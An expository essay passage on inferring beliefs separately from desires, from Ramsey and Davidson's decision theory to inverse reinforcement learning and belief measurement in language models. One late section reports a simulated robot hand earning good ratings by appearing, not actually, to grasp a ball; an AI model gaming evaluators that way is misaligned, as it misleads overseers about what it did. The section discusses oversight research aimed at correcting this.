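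Mr Smith's case shows that this advantage is real. Suppose he enjoys everything half as much if his wife dies, and an investigator asks him to compare two prospects. In the first, the operation goes ahead, and he gets $100 if she lives and nothing if she dies. In the second, a fair coin decides. If it lands heads, she lives and he gets $100; if tails, she dies and he gets nothing. Both prospects have the same two possible outcomes, so it doesn't matter how her death would affect the value of money to him. He is indifferent between the prospects only if he believes to degree ½ that the operation will succeed.

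Ramsey's method can therefore find the belief that Mr Smith's bets don't reveal. But nobody can make his wife's survival depend on a coin toss, so the investigator has to ask him to imagine it, which raises Jeffrey's objection and makes the method rely on introspection. The offer is at least consistent, unlike one that promises a successful operation if the operation fails.

Baccelli replies that if no outcome is available in more than one state, a theory like Ramsey's cannot express the problem, and otherwise it has the same problem as Savage's. The coin must still be neutral, and if heads doubled the value of everything, the comparison would again give the wrong belief. Ramsey therefore did not derive the separation from choices alone. His assumption is still less doubtful than Savage's, because it is much easier to believe that a coin leaves the value of money unchanged than that a wife's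 death does.

### Preferences without gambles

The theory Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* requires no gambles. Instead, people rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true. "£36 and rain" and "£36 and no rain" are different propositions, so the theory does not have to assume that money has the same value in both cases. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's representation theorem in the 1960s.

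Belief enters through propositions that leave something open. If X and Y cannot both be true, the value of "X or Y" is an average of their values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is:

value of "X or Y" = [belief in X × value of X + belief in Y × value of Y] ÷ [belief in X + belief in Y]

Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or wet. If sun has a value of 2 for a person, cloud a value of 0, and "sunny or cloudy" a value of 1, that person thinks sun and cloud are equally likely. But the investigator does not know these values in advance, and more than one combination of beliefs and values can produce the same ranking of the options.

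Take two people, C and D. C believes in each kind of weather to degree ⅓. D believes in sun to degree ½, in cloud to degree ⅓ and in wet weather to degree ⅙. They value the possibilities as follows:

| Tomorrow will be | Value to C | Value to D |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 1.33 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cloudy | 0 | 0 |
| Sunny or wet | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy or wet | −1 | −1.33 |
| Wet | −2 | −4 |

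C and D rank everything in the same order, although C thinks sun and rain equally likely and D thinks sun three times as likely as rain. A longer list of propositions would not necessarily distinguish them. If *v* is the value of a possibility to C, on a scale where the value of not knowing anything about tomorrow's weather is 0, D's figures come from these rules:

- D's belief = C's belief × (1 + *v*/4)
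- D's value = *v* ÷ (1 + *v*/4)

For any possibility, belief times value is the same for C and D. If the two people divide the weather more finely and D's figures still follow these rules, so will D's averages. A larger *v* always gives D a larger value, so the ranking stays the same.

Replacing the ¼ in these rules with another number gives another set of beliefs that fits. The number can be positive or negative, but it must be small enough to keep every probability above zero. Usually, more than one set of beliefs still fits. But if a person's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, any number other than zero would make some probabilities negative, so Bolker's theorem gives unique probabilities.

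Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's impossible acts and Ramsey's imaginary offers, but loses some of the precision that gambles provide. It also depends on preferences that people usually cannot express by choosing, such as preferring a sunny day to a cloudy one. Adding people's judgments about which of two things is more likely to the theory can make the probabilities unique. So can adding conditional possibilities, as Bradley's later theory does, because they work much like gambles.

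### Evidence beyond bets

Separating belief from utility may not matter for some purposes. An insurer, for example, can often use the product of the two to predict which policies someone will buy. Baccelli accepts this but points out that the product does not help someone who wants an expert's opinion. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft, also argues that two descriptions may predict the same preferences but describe different states of mind. Ramsey would have had reason to agree, because he thought of a belief as a cause of action.

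Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's approach, as Baccelli explains it, adds stated preferences about imaginary lotteries. The investigator gives Mr Smith the chance that his wife will survive, so his own belief no longer affects his answers. Suppose that chance is ½ in both of these lotteries:

- she lives and he gets $50, or she dies and he gets nothing
- she lives and he gets nothing, or she dies and he gets $100

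If he enjoys everything half as much after her death, he is indifferent, which shows that $100 then would matter as much to him as $50 if she lived. Since he is also indifferent between real bets of $50 on success and $100 on failure, he must think success and failure equally likely.

These lotteries are much like Ramsey's coin tosses between worlds, and nobody can carry out either. The theory also requires people to compare lotteries in which the chance of survival differs. Baccelli objects that this means comparing choices made with different sets of beliefs, which nobody ever has to do. Even these comparisons cannot measure the belief of a husband who would no longer care about anything after a failure. They can only show that he ignores bets on failure because money would then mean nothing to him, not because he thinks failure impossible.

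New information is another possible source of evidence. Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 working paper, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, bases a theory on how people's preferences change when they learn more about which state is likely. Karni and Schmeidler (2016) generalized the result. Suppose hospital records convince Mr Smith that the chance of success is ¾. He now finds $10 on success as good as $60 on failure, a ratio of 6. He thinks success is three times as likely as failure, which accounts for a factor of 3, so money must matter twice as much to him if she lives. Before he saw the records, he found $50 on success as good as $100 on failure. The difference in how much money matters to him accounts for that whole ratio of 2, so he must have thought success and failure equally likely.

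This works only if the investigator knows what the person came to believe. If the news tripled the person's odds of success, the ratio would have gone from 2 to 6 whatever those odds had been before. The investigator therefore has to assume that the person accepted the hospital's figure, as Mosteller and Nogee assumed that their subjects accepted the stated odds.

Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the event. An archer might hit a target eight times out of ten when he tries to hit it, and twice out of ten when he tries to miss. If a hit pays more than a miss, he tries to hit, so he gives the prize for a hit a weight of 0.8 and the prize for a miss a weight of 0.2. If a miss pays more, he tries to miss, and the weights are reversed.

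An investigator might suspect that money matters twice as much to the archer after a hit. Halving the weights for a hit gives 0.4 and 0.2 when he tries, and 0.1 and 0.8 when he does not. The numbers in each pair must add up to 1 to represent beliefs, so the investigator would have to multiply the first pair by 5/3 and the second by 10/9. But the archer also chooses between bets that reward a hit and bets that reward a miss, and multiplying their values by different amounts would change some of those choices, so the suspicion does not fit his behaviour.

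Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that influencing the event does not itself make the person worse off, and that the way money's value depends on the event is the same for every bet. The result does not apply to Mr Smith, who has no influence on the operation. Baccelli also shows that some people who do not maximize expected utility can reveal their beliefs by choosing even without influence over events, which several economists had thought necessary. These include people who judge each option by the least favourable of several probabilities. The same can be true of people who weight the better prize differently from the worse one, because their weights change with the bet, as the archer's do. However, their weights may combine belief with an attitude to uncertainty, and this second result does not extend to the ordinary expected utility that Ramsey assumed.

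*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) proposes asking about a "proxy", something the person has no stake in once they know which state has occurred. For Mr Smith, this might be the result of a sealed medical test. The investigator would ask him how likely a positive result is if his wife survives, and how likely it is if she dies. Bets can measure both beliefs because each concerns a single state, and within that state the value of money affects all the prizes equally.

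Suppose the husband's answers are 0.8 if his wife survives and 0.2 if she dies, and the investigator knows that the husband's overall degree of belief in a positive result is ½. If *b* is the husband's degree of belief that she will survive, then 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = ½, so *b* is ½. The investigator could not get the overall figure from ordinary bets on the test, because a positive result also makes it more likely that the wife will live and that money will keep its value for the husband. The investigator would need another source, such as published test results that the husband trusts.

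None of these methods has become standard in economics. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) attributes this largely to the complicated and cumbersome data that most proposed solutions require, and describes the problem as "both hard-to-solve and still open".

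## What did Davidson's philosophy take from the method?

Ramsey's imaginary investigator and the Stanford experimenters had to explain their offers in words, and they assumed that the person choosing understood those words as they did. Davidson came to think that this left out a third unknown, because we have to work out what people mean, as well as what they believe and want, from what they say and do. In much of his later philosophy of language, he tried to do for meaning what Ramsey had done for belief and value.

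### From the laboratory to language

In an interview in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) recalls that Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey taught him decision theory at Stanford, and that he then rediscovered Ramsey's method. McKinsey also asked him to help write an essay on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of meaning. When McKinsey died, Davidson wrote the essay alone, which drew him into the philosophy of language. He later said that he might not have appreciated the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth if he had not already learned from decision theory what a serious theory was like.

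Davidson's interest in decisions had always been partly ethical. In *Behavioral science research; The decision process*, a 1961 radio programme from the University of Michigan Broadcasting Service, he said that his main question was how people ought to behave, though he thought this was closely related to how they do behave. Suppes complained on the same programme that decision theory was static. It took people's beliefs and values as given, and did not explain how people acquire them or why their choices change.

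Davidson found the second problem hard to ignore after an experiment he ran with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith, which he described in "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974). Subjects chose between the same pairs of options in session after session. The options were too complicated for people to remember their earlier answers, and nobody received a payoff until the end, so they had no results to learn from. Even so, cycles of the kind that Davidson and Marschak looked for gradually disappeared, and after six sessions the subjects were almost perfectly consistent. Making choices seemed to change later ones. Yet when Davidson treated the option a person had chosen more often from each pair as the one they really preferred, he found hardly any cycles, even with the early sessions included. He could not find a formal theory that explained both results, and gave up experimental psychology.

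Suppes turned to mathematical theories of learning, which describe how responses change from one trial to the next. Davidson instead drew a conclusion about the limits of such experiments. If someone's choices form a cycle, their preferences may be inconsistent, but they may also have changed their mind, misread an option, or seen a difference between two offers that the experimenter thought were the same. To rule out these other explanations, the experimenter has to assume a good deal about what the person believes and wants, and in doing so already treats the person as mostly consistent.

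Davidson compared this with measuring length. If one rod were longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, no numbers could represent their lengths, and the whole theory of length would be false. In practice we would suspect our comparisons of the rods. He thought decision theory, too, had to be judged as a whole, by whether it makes sense of a person's choices overall.

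Davidson and his colleagues had made a similar point in 1955, when they stressed that they could not tell from a failed check which of a student's answers was at fault. But a theory judged as a whole can still fail. Four of the nineteen Stanford students made choices that fitted no utility scale, and the experimenters accepted this instead of inventing changes of mind to explain it.

### Solving for belief and meaning

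In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson compared the decision theorist's problem with that of someone trying to understand an unknown language. A person's choice depends on what they believe and what they want, just as whether they hold a sentence true depends on what they believe and what the sentence means to them.

Suppose a visitor notices that a speaker holds a certain sentence true whenever the coffee is ready. The sentence may mean that the coffee is ready, or it may mean that the tea is ready and the speaker mistakes coffee for tea. As with the two people who valued a bet on rain at £9, a single observation fits more than one pair of explanations.

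Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and usually right about things they can both see, then looks for meanings that fit. On this assumption, the sentence is about coffee. Philosophers call the assumption the principle of charity, and W. V. Quine had already used it in his account of translating an unknown language. Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that Quine let the translator set charity aside if doing so made the translation strikingly simpler, whereas Davidson considered it much harder to avoid. He thought that an interpreter who did not assume a large measure of agreement would find the speaker unintelligible.

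Charity thus serves the same purpose as Ramsey's even-chance event, but it is a much rougher tool. Ramsey's investigator can test whether a person treats a coin as an even chance, and most people in the Stanford pilot studies did not. An interpreter, however, cannot find out which of a speaker's beliefs are true before knowing what any of the speaker's sentences mean. Charity is also an assumption about most beliefs rather than any particular one, so it does not give an exact starting value such as ½.

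Davidson admits that there is "no such precise trick" for meaning, and that several interpretations may fit equally well if each comes with suitable beliefs. He finds this no more troubling than being able to give a weight in grams or ounces. The comparison understates the problem if two interpretations disagree about whether the speaker has made a mistake, because converting grams to ounces doesn't require deciding whether anyone is wrong.

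Davidson took more directly from Ramsey the idea that we can learn from a pattern what we can't learn from any single observation. One indifference tells us little about a person, but many of them, combined with rules about how they must fit together, yield a scale. Ramsey used his axioms as the rules, while Davidson used the laws of logic and standards of good evidence. Davidson thought that a creature that broke these rules too badly would have no beliefs for us to discover.

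### Why the gambles had to go

To interpret a speaker's less obvious sentences, an interpreter needs to know how strongly the speaker believes each sentence, not just which ones the speaker holds true. In an example of Davidson's that Rabinowicz quotes, one sentence seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof. If becoming more confident of that sentence makes the speaker more confident of another, the second may mean that it is raining.

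Davidson could not use Ramsey's method to measure a person's degrees of belief first and then interpret their language. When an investigator offers someone a horse if a coin lands heads, the person has to understand that the coin will decide whether they get the horse, and the investigator has to know that they understand. Davidson argues that an interpreter could not know this without already understanding much of the person's language. The coin must also be ethically neutral, and the prospect of winning a horse must not affect how likely the person thinks heads is. Experimenters can look for situations that meet these conditions, but a general theory of interpretation has to work in other situations too.

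The difficulty remains when people act instead of speaking. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson gave the example of a man who takes an apple when offered an apple and a pear. He may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left. Varying the offer can rule out some of these explanations, but it is hard to present a gamble without words.

In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) rejects the claim that experimental tests of decision theory require an interpretation of speech. He also disputes Davidson's broader view that creatures without language have no beliefs. He points out that small children act intentionally well before they can talk, and that as they learn to crawl they seem to form beliefs about what they can and cannot do.

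Both men have a point about the Stanford experiment. Nobody had to interpret the syllables ZOJ and ZEJ, and the students' choices determined real payments. But the experimenters read the offers aloud in English, and they suspected that one student's results were unstable because he had difficulty with the language. An experimenter who shares a language with the subjects can usually assume they understand, and check if something looks wrong. Davidson's argument matters more to someone who wants to explain how anyone could understand another person without assuming any of this.

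### Preferring one sentence true

Davidson first presented his solution in 1978. He started from a single attitude, preferring that one sentence be true rather than another. An interpreter might discover that someone has this preference without knowing what either sentence means. The preference depends on how likely the person thinks various things are, how much they want them, and what the sentences mean, so Davidson hoped to recover all three from it. He called the result the Unified Theory.

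For the mathematics, he borrowed Jeffrey's theory, in which people rank propositions instead of gambles, and replaced the propositions with sentences. Jeffrey's formulas require the investigator to recognize words such as "not" and "or", so the interpreter has to find these first. Davidson looked for a connective meaning "not both", because logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from it alone. Write the unknown connective as ∘. If it means "not both", then:

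- *s* ∘ *s* means "not *s*"
- *t* ∘ (*t* ∘ *t*) means "not both *t* and not *t*", which is true whatever *t* means

Jeffrey gives a value of 0 to any sentence that is bound to be true, because no one learns anything from it. Such a sentence is equivalent to "*s* or not *s*", so its value is a weighted average of the values of *s* and "not *s*". Therefore *s* and "not *s*" cannot both be better than this sentence, or both worse. The interpreter looks for a connective that always fits this pattern in the person's preferences.

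Davidson had made two earlier attempts. In 1979 he began with "one or the other but not both", assuming that such a sentence would never rank above or below both of its parts. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that it can. Rabinowicz gives an example in which a ticket is equally likely to bring nothing, a book or a record, worth 0, 2 and 3. "Nothing or the book" is then worth 1, and "nothing or the record" is worth 1.5. Exactly one of these two sentences is true if the ticket brings the book or the record, which is worth 2.5, more than either sentence.

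According to Rabinowicz, the final version also needs repair. "Neither … nor" could pass the test, because it would turn the second formula into a contradiction, and the ranking excludes contradictions. An extra condition rules this out. A connective that means "it is improbable that both" is harder to exclude. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter could adopt "not both" as a hypothesis and see whether the rest of the person's preferences then make sense. This fits Davidson's view that we must test such theories as a whole.

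Once the interpreter can recognize "not", preferences begin to reveal beliefs. Suppose that winning a raffle and getting a pay rise would be equally good news to someone. Not getting the rise would be a blow, but not winning the raffle would hardly matter. The person must think the raffle win less likely, because it is less disappointing to miss something one did not expect. In general:

belief in *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − value of *s* ÷ value of "not *s*")

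For C, who ranked tomorrow's weather in the earlier example, a sunny day had a value of 2 and a day that was not sunny had a value of −1. The formula gives C a degree of belief in sun of 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or ⅓.

The interpreter then turns to what the sentences mean. If a person's confidence in a sentence rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it is not, the interpreter tentatively takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. Sentences about things harder to observe get their meaning from what the person counts as evidence for them. The interpreter aims for a theory of the kind Tarski developed, which shows how the truth of each sentence depends on its parts, so that a limited vocabulary can account for an unlimited number of sentences.

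By giving up gambles, Davidson lost a way to distinguish C from D. D ranked every kind of weather in the same order as C but believed in sun to degree ½, so their preferences between sentences about the weather do not reveal the difference. Ramsey's imaginary coin toss would reveal it. C would find a toss-up between sun and rain exactly as good as a cloudy day, since ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. For D, the toss-up would be worth ½ × 1.33 + ½ × (−4), or about −1.33, so D would prefer the cloudy day. Davidson regarded the loss as appropriate because he expected some indeterminacy in interpretation. But Ramsey could have measured the difference between C and D, at least in principle, so it is more than a choice of units, such as grams or ounces.

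### Real interpreters and missing sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that linguists do not study new languages this way, nor do children learn their first language this way. Davidson replied that he never meant to describe how they do it. Real interpreters assume a great deal about the people they meet and have far more evidence than his theory uses. He wanted to show that even very thin evidence could in principle be enough, and so to explain what makes thought and speech understandable to other people.

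This reply is fair, but it relies much more on the proof that the evidence could be enough. Rabinowicz argues that there is no such proof, because no language has enough sentences. Jeffrey's theory depends on Bolker's theorem, which applies only if what the person ranks meets two conditions. It must always be possible to make a consistent sentence more specific, and for any collection of sentences, even an infinite one, there must be a single sentence exactly as strong as all of them together.

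A language cannot meet both demands. For example, a language might have a separate sentence for each toss in an endless series, such as "the first toss lands heads", and combine these with "not", "and" and "or". Any sentence in it mentions only a finite number of tosses, so a speaker can always make it more specific by adding another. But the second demand requires a sentence equivalent to "every toss lands heads". That sentence would break the first demand, because it settles everything the language can describe and so cannot be made more specific. Rabinowicz proves that the same conflict arises in any language, since the sentences of a language can always be put in a numbered list.

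Rabinowicz also suggests how one might defend Davidson. An interpreter may need only an approximate measure of a person's beliefs and values, and a rich enough language might provide one. Davidson already accepted that some questions of interpretation have no single answer. He and Suppes had faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they replaced Ramsey's infinite series of halfway points with six sums of money, but they proved that the six sums were enough to fix a scale. Rabinowicz thinks a comparable proof for sentences would be far from trivial, and is surprised that Davidson never discussed the problem.

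Even with such a proof, an interpreter would have to find out which sentences a person prefers to be true. Davidson says that if the interpreter's first way of detecting these preferences is wrong, the results will make no sense, and the interpreter can try another. Rabinowicz notes that Davidson does not explain what such a method might be. The Stanford students could show which gamble they preferred by playing it, but people can rarely make a sentence true just by choosing it.

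## How does the method compare with programs that infer beliefs and rewards together?

Computer scientists who want to learn what people value usually start with evidence that is much easier to collect than preferences between sentences, such as the routes people take or how they play a game. Like Ramsey, they have to separate people's desires from their beliefs.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

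In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" as it can, where the reward is a number that programmers assign to each result. In chess they can use 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it is much harder to write down a reward for cleaning a table. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the behaviour of an agent (any person or machine that acts) to work out what reward it is pursuing.

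In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

The usual model treats behaviour as a series of choices. At each step the agent is in some state, such as standing at a particular corner, and takes an action that brings a reward and leads to another state. The agent values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects to follow, which depend on where it believes the action will lead. Most versions also allow for mistakes. In one common version, the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the gap in value, so an agent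 might choose the better of two actions about nine times in ten when the gap is 2.2 units.

In its basic form, the method assumes that the agent's beliefs about the outcomes of its actions are correct. Economists separately developed nearly the same mathematics and call this assumption rational expectations. It resembles Mosteller and Nogee's assumption that their subjects believed the stated odds.

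Rawat and Rust show why researchers need some such assumption. In a world with ten states and two actions, researchers can observe only ten numbers from behaviour, which are how often the agent takes the first action in each state. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 211 unknowns: 200 for beliefs, ten for rewards and one for how much the agent discounts the future. If researchers take the beliefs and the discounting as given, ten unknowns remain to match the ten numbers. They get down to ten only if they have also fixed the reward of one action in each state.

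If researchers set those rewards wrongly, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose a researcher adds 5 to the reward for turning towards a corner and subtracts 5 from the reward for every action the agent can take there. Ignoring any discount for delay, the changes cancel and the model predicts the same behaviour. But if roadworks later make the turn lead somewhere else, the model still adds 5 for the turn but no longer subtracts 5 afterwards, so it may predict the wrong route.

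### A café that may be shut

Suppose someone walks past a side street with a café on it and has lunch at another café farther on. The near café is open, but nobody can see this from the main road. A program that assumes the walker's beliefs are correct will infer that the walker likes the far café enough to make up for the longer walk. But the walker may prefer the near café and believe it is shut.

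A program that infers beliefs and rewards together considers both explanations. It works as follows:

1. The programmer writes a model of how any combination of beliefs and rewards would lead the person to act.
2. The programmer gives each combination a prior probability, which says how likely it is before anyone sees the person act.
3. The program calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each combination.
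4. It multiplies this figure by the prior probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the walker in the café example is equally likely to prefer either café, taking distance into account, and has a 0.2 chance of believing the near one is shut. Suppose also that people do what seems best to them nine times out of ten.

| Preferred café | Believes near café is | Prior probability | Chance of going to the far café | Product | Updated probability |
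|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | open | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.621 |
| Far | shut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| Near | open | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| Near | shut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |

The program now gives a probability of 0.78 that the walker prefers the far café. If it had assumed that the walker knew the near café was open, the figure would have been 0.9. The probability that the walker thinks the near café is shut has also risen, from 0.2 to 0.31.

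If the walker's belief never changes, watching the same walk every day would not settle which café they prefer. The probability that they prefer the far one would level off at 5/6. That figure depends on the programmer's priors. If the programmer had thought the walker equally likely to believe the near café was open or shut, the same walks would have led to ⅔.

An observer learns more from what the walker does after seeing a sign on the main road that says the near café is open, because the sign changes what the walker believes without changing what they like. If the walker still goes to the far café, the probability that they prefer it rises to 0.97. If they turn into the side street, the probability that they prefer the near café is 0.72, and it is slightly more likely than not that on the day before they had thought it was shut.

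### Explaining imaginary walkers

The psychologist Chris Baker and colleagues used this kind of inference to model how people read one another's minds. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes their 2009 and 2017 models as relating a person's actions to beliefs, desires and percepts (what the person can see). *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes how the 2017 model assigns probabilities to combinations of a goal and a belief, and revises those probabilities as the person moves. The calculation repeats the café table at every step, with an extra factor for how the person's belief changes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the agent sees something, revises its belief and chooses an action that suits its goal.

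*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also allowed for temptation. In its model, an agent may divide the value of a reward by an amount that grows with the delay. Such an agent might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In one of their examples, an imaginary walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route and passing a closed noodle shop. The walker may be avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program allows for both explanations and for mistakes by the walker. If the walker was sure the noodle shop was open, the route is probable only if they like noodles, but the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles if they knew the shop was closed.

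Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with those of 40 people for this route and 31 people for another, on which the walker stopped at a doughnut shop. For both routes, the program and the people had the same three highest-scoring types of explanation. In another test, a walker went to the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker nevertheless preferred the vegetarian café, and 54% of 50 judges agreed.

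The last result is close to an even split, so the judges' responses barely support the program's answer. The walkers were imaginary, so they had no true preferences against which to check the judges or the program. The comparison suggests that the program's explanations of behaviour are much like people's, but both may be wrong. Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate such programs.

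### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, measured one unknown before the other, as Ramsey had, but they started with beliefs and he started with utilities. They gave people tasks with known goals and inferred from each person's actions how that person thought the controls worked. They could then use these beliefs to infer what people wanted in other tasks.

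The first step requires more than one task. With a single task, any action can be explained by supposing that the player believes it will produce the best possible result. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks and required the same beliefs to fit them all.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and the program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. In a second condition, the program inferred where each player was trying to go and chose the action that would actually take the craft there. The players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

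The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that they were accurate. Players with slow reactions might also seem to expect a slower game. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could have made landing easier for anyone.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a program that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time, in a simulation where they knew the true beliefs and rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than a program that learned the beliefs first. They say their own method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that in practice not knowing the rewards usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

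In sport, researchers sometimes know the rewards without running an experiment. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. On that assumption, the direction of the serves reveals how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that researchers cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour unless they assume something about how it chooses. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns an agent's rewards into behaviour, including any biases and false beliefs. Any reward is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway.

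The person who walks to the far café may therefore be:

- someone who wants to eat there and chooses sensibly
- someone who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule
- someone who hates the far café and always does what they like least

Watching the agent for longer cannot rule out any of these, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not lead to a realistic account of a person, because an account that included all the person's biases would be longer than one in which the person wants nothing. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more symbols to add that the agent wants nothing. Similarly, turning a sensible agent into one that hates the far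 café and always does what it likes least takes little more than two minus signs. This part of the argument is less formal, because program length depends on the programming language, but it is convincing for any ordinary language.

Ramsey's method is open to the same objection. Suppose someone always chooses the option with the lowest expected utility, and that receiving nothing, £9 and £36 have utilities of 0, −3 and −6 for them. An investigator who assumes they choose the option with the highest expected utility will record 0, 3 and 6. If this person is indifferent between £9 for certain and £36 if it rains (and nothing otherwise), both sets of utilities imply a degree of belief in rain of ½. The investigator gets the belief right but the desires backwards. Someone who had memorized a consistent set of answers could also satisfy all of Ramsey's axioms without wanting anything.

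Ramsey avoids these possibilities only by assuming that people choose what they expect to be best. His axioms can be used to detect choices that fit no scale, but a person whose choices fit one may not have been trying to maximize it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points "normative assumptions" and hold that every method of this kind needs some. Davidson's principle of charity is another example.

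It is easy to accept that people are not systematically trying to make things worse for themselves, but harder to choose between more plausible planners. The walker who stops for a doughnut may have given in to temptation or may just like doughnuts, and someone who undervalues an even-chance gamble may dislike risk or give the better prize too little weight. Theories that differ in these ways can fit the same choices and still lead to different recommendations for the person.

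### When can researchers recover both?

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes two ways around the impossibility result. Researchers can assume a model of how people choose, though a small error in the model may make the inferred reward badly wrong. They can also collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, as Reddy and colleagues did, and learn from it how behaviour relates to reward.

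Economists have found conditions under which ordinary behaviour is enough to infer both preferences and beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reports that work published in 2021 does this from sequences of choices, even when the beliefs may be mistaken. The 2021 method requires enough variation in behaviour and "exclusion restrictions", assumptions that something affects one part of the model and not another.

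A price cut at the near café could serve this purpose. It makes lunch there more attractive, but we might assume it does not affect whether the walker thinks the café is open. A large enough cut would persuade someone who prefers the far café to choose the near one, but not someone who is sure the near one is shut. The assumption could fail if the walker took an advertisement for the lower price as a sign that the café was open. Ramsey similarly worried that offering someone a bet could change their beliefs.

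Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that rewards can be recovered, except for an arbitrary constant, by watching an agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. The proof still takes the agent's beliefs about each environment as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) accepts that behaviour may only partly reveal how an agent thinks the world works, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation. Elliott similarly uses upper and lower limits when an investigator cannot find an exact degree of belief.

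### Feedback from people who misjudge what they see

Companies train many AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour. A rating depends on what the evaluator thinks the system did. In one early experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave the hand good ratings when it was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball.

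Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret each rating according to what the evaluator believed. Suppose an evaluator values a successful grasp at 8 points and smooth movement at 2, and gives 10 points to a hand that moves smoothly but only seems to hold the ball. A program with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs will attribute the 10 points to the grasp and the smooth movement together, whereas a program built on the assumption that the evaluator saw correctly will attribute all 10 to smooth movement.

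The program needs another rating to separate the two values. If the evaluator gives 2 points to a video in which they see smooth movement but no grasp, the grasp must be worth 8. If they always believe that both features are present or both absent, the program can learn only the total from their ratings. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what they see, whether true or not, cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

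The proof assumes the program has full information about how the evaluator forms a rating, except for what they value. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic and show that a less exact model of the evaluator's beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to include the true one. They suggest building it from large AI models but have not tested the idea. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes beliefs are correct, whereas this approach allows false beliefs but requires knowing what they are.

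### Bets for language models

Researchers have also begun to measure the beliefs and values of language models from their choices. Some of Ramsey's questions are easier to put to a model than to a person, because a researcher can start each conversation afresh, whereas the students in Davidson and Marschak's pilot study remembered their earlier answers. Indifference can also be easier to observe. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with no preference between options A and B should give each label a probability of one half, which researchers can read directly from the model's calculations. This holds only if the model has no bias towards whichever option comes first, like the bias some people in the Stanford pilot studies had towards heads.

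Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to 16 different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a social deduction game called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision. For example, these three instructions are equivalent for a model that maximizes the expected number of points:

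- act if the probability is above ⅓
- act on the basis that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm
- take a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not

Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They required the chance of acting to rise with the belief, a condition they took from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed more confidence to act when the decision was framed as a bet.

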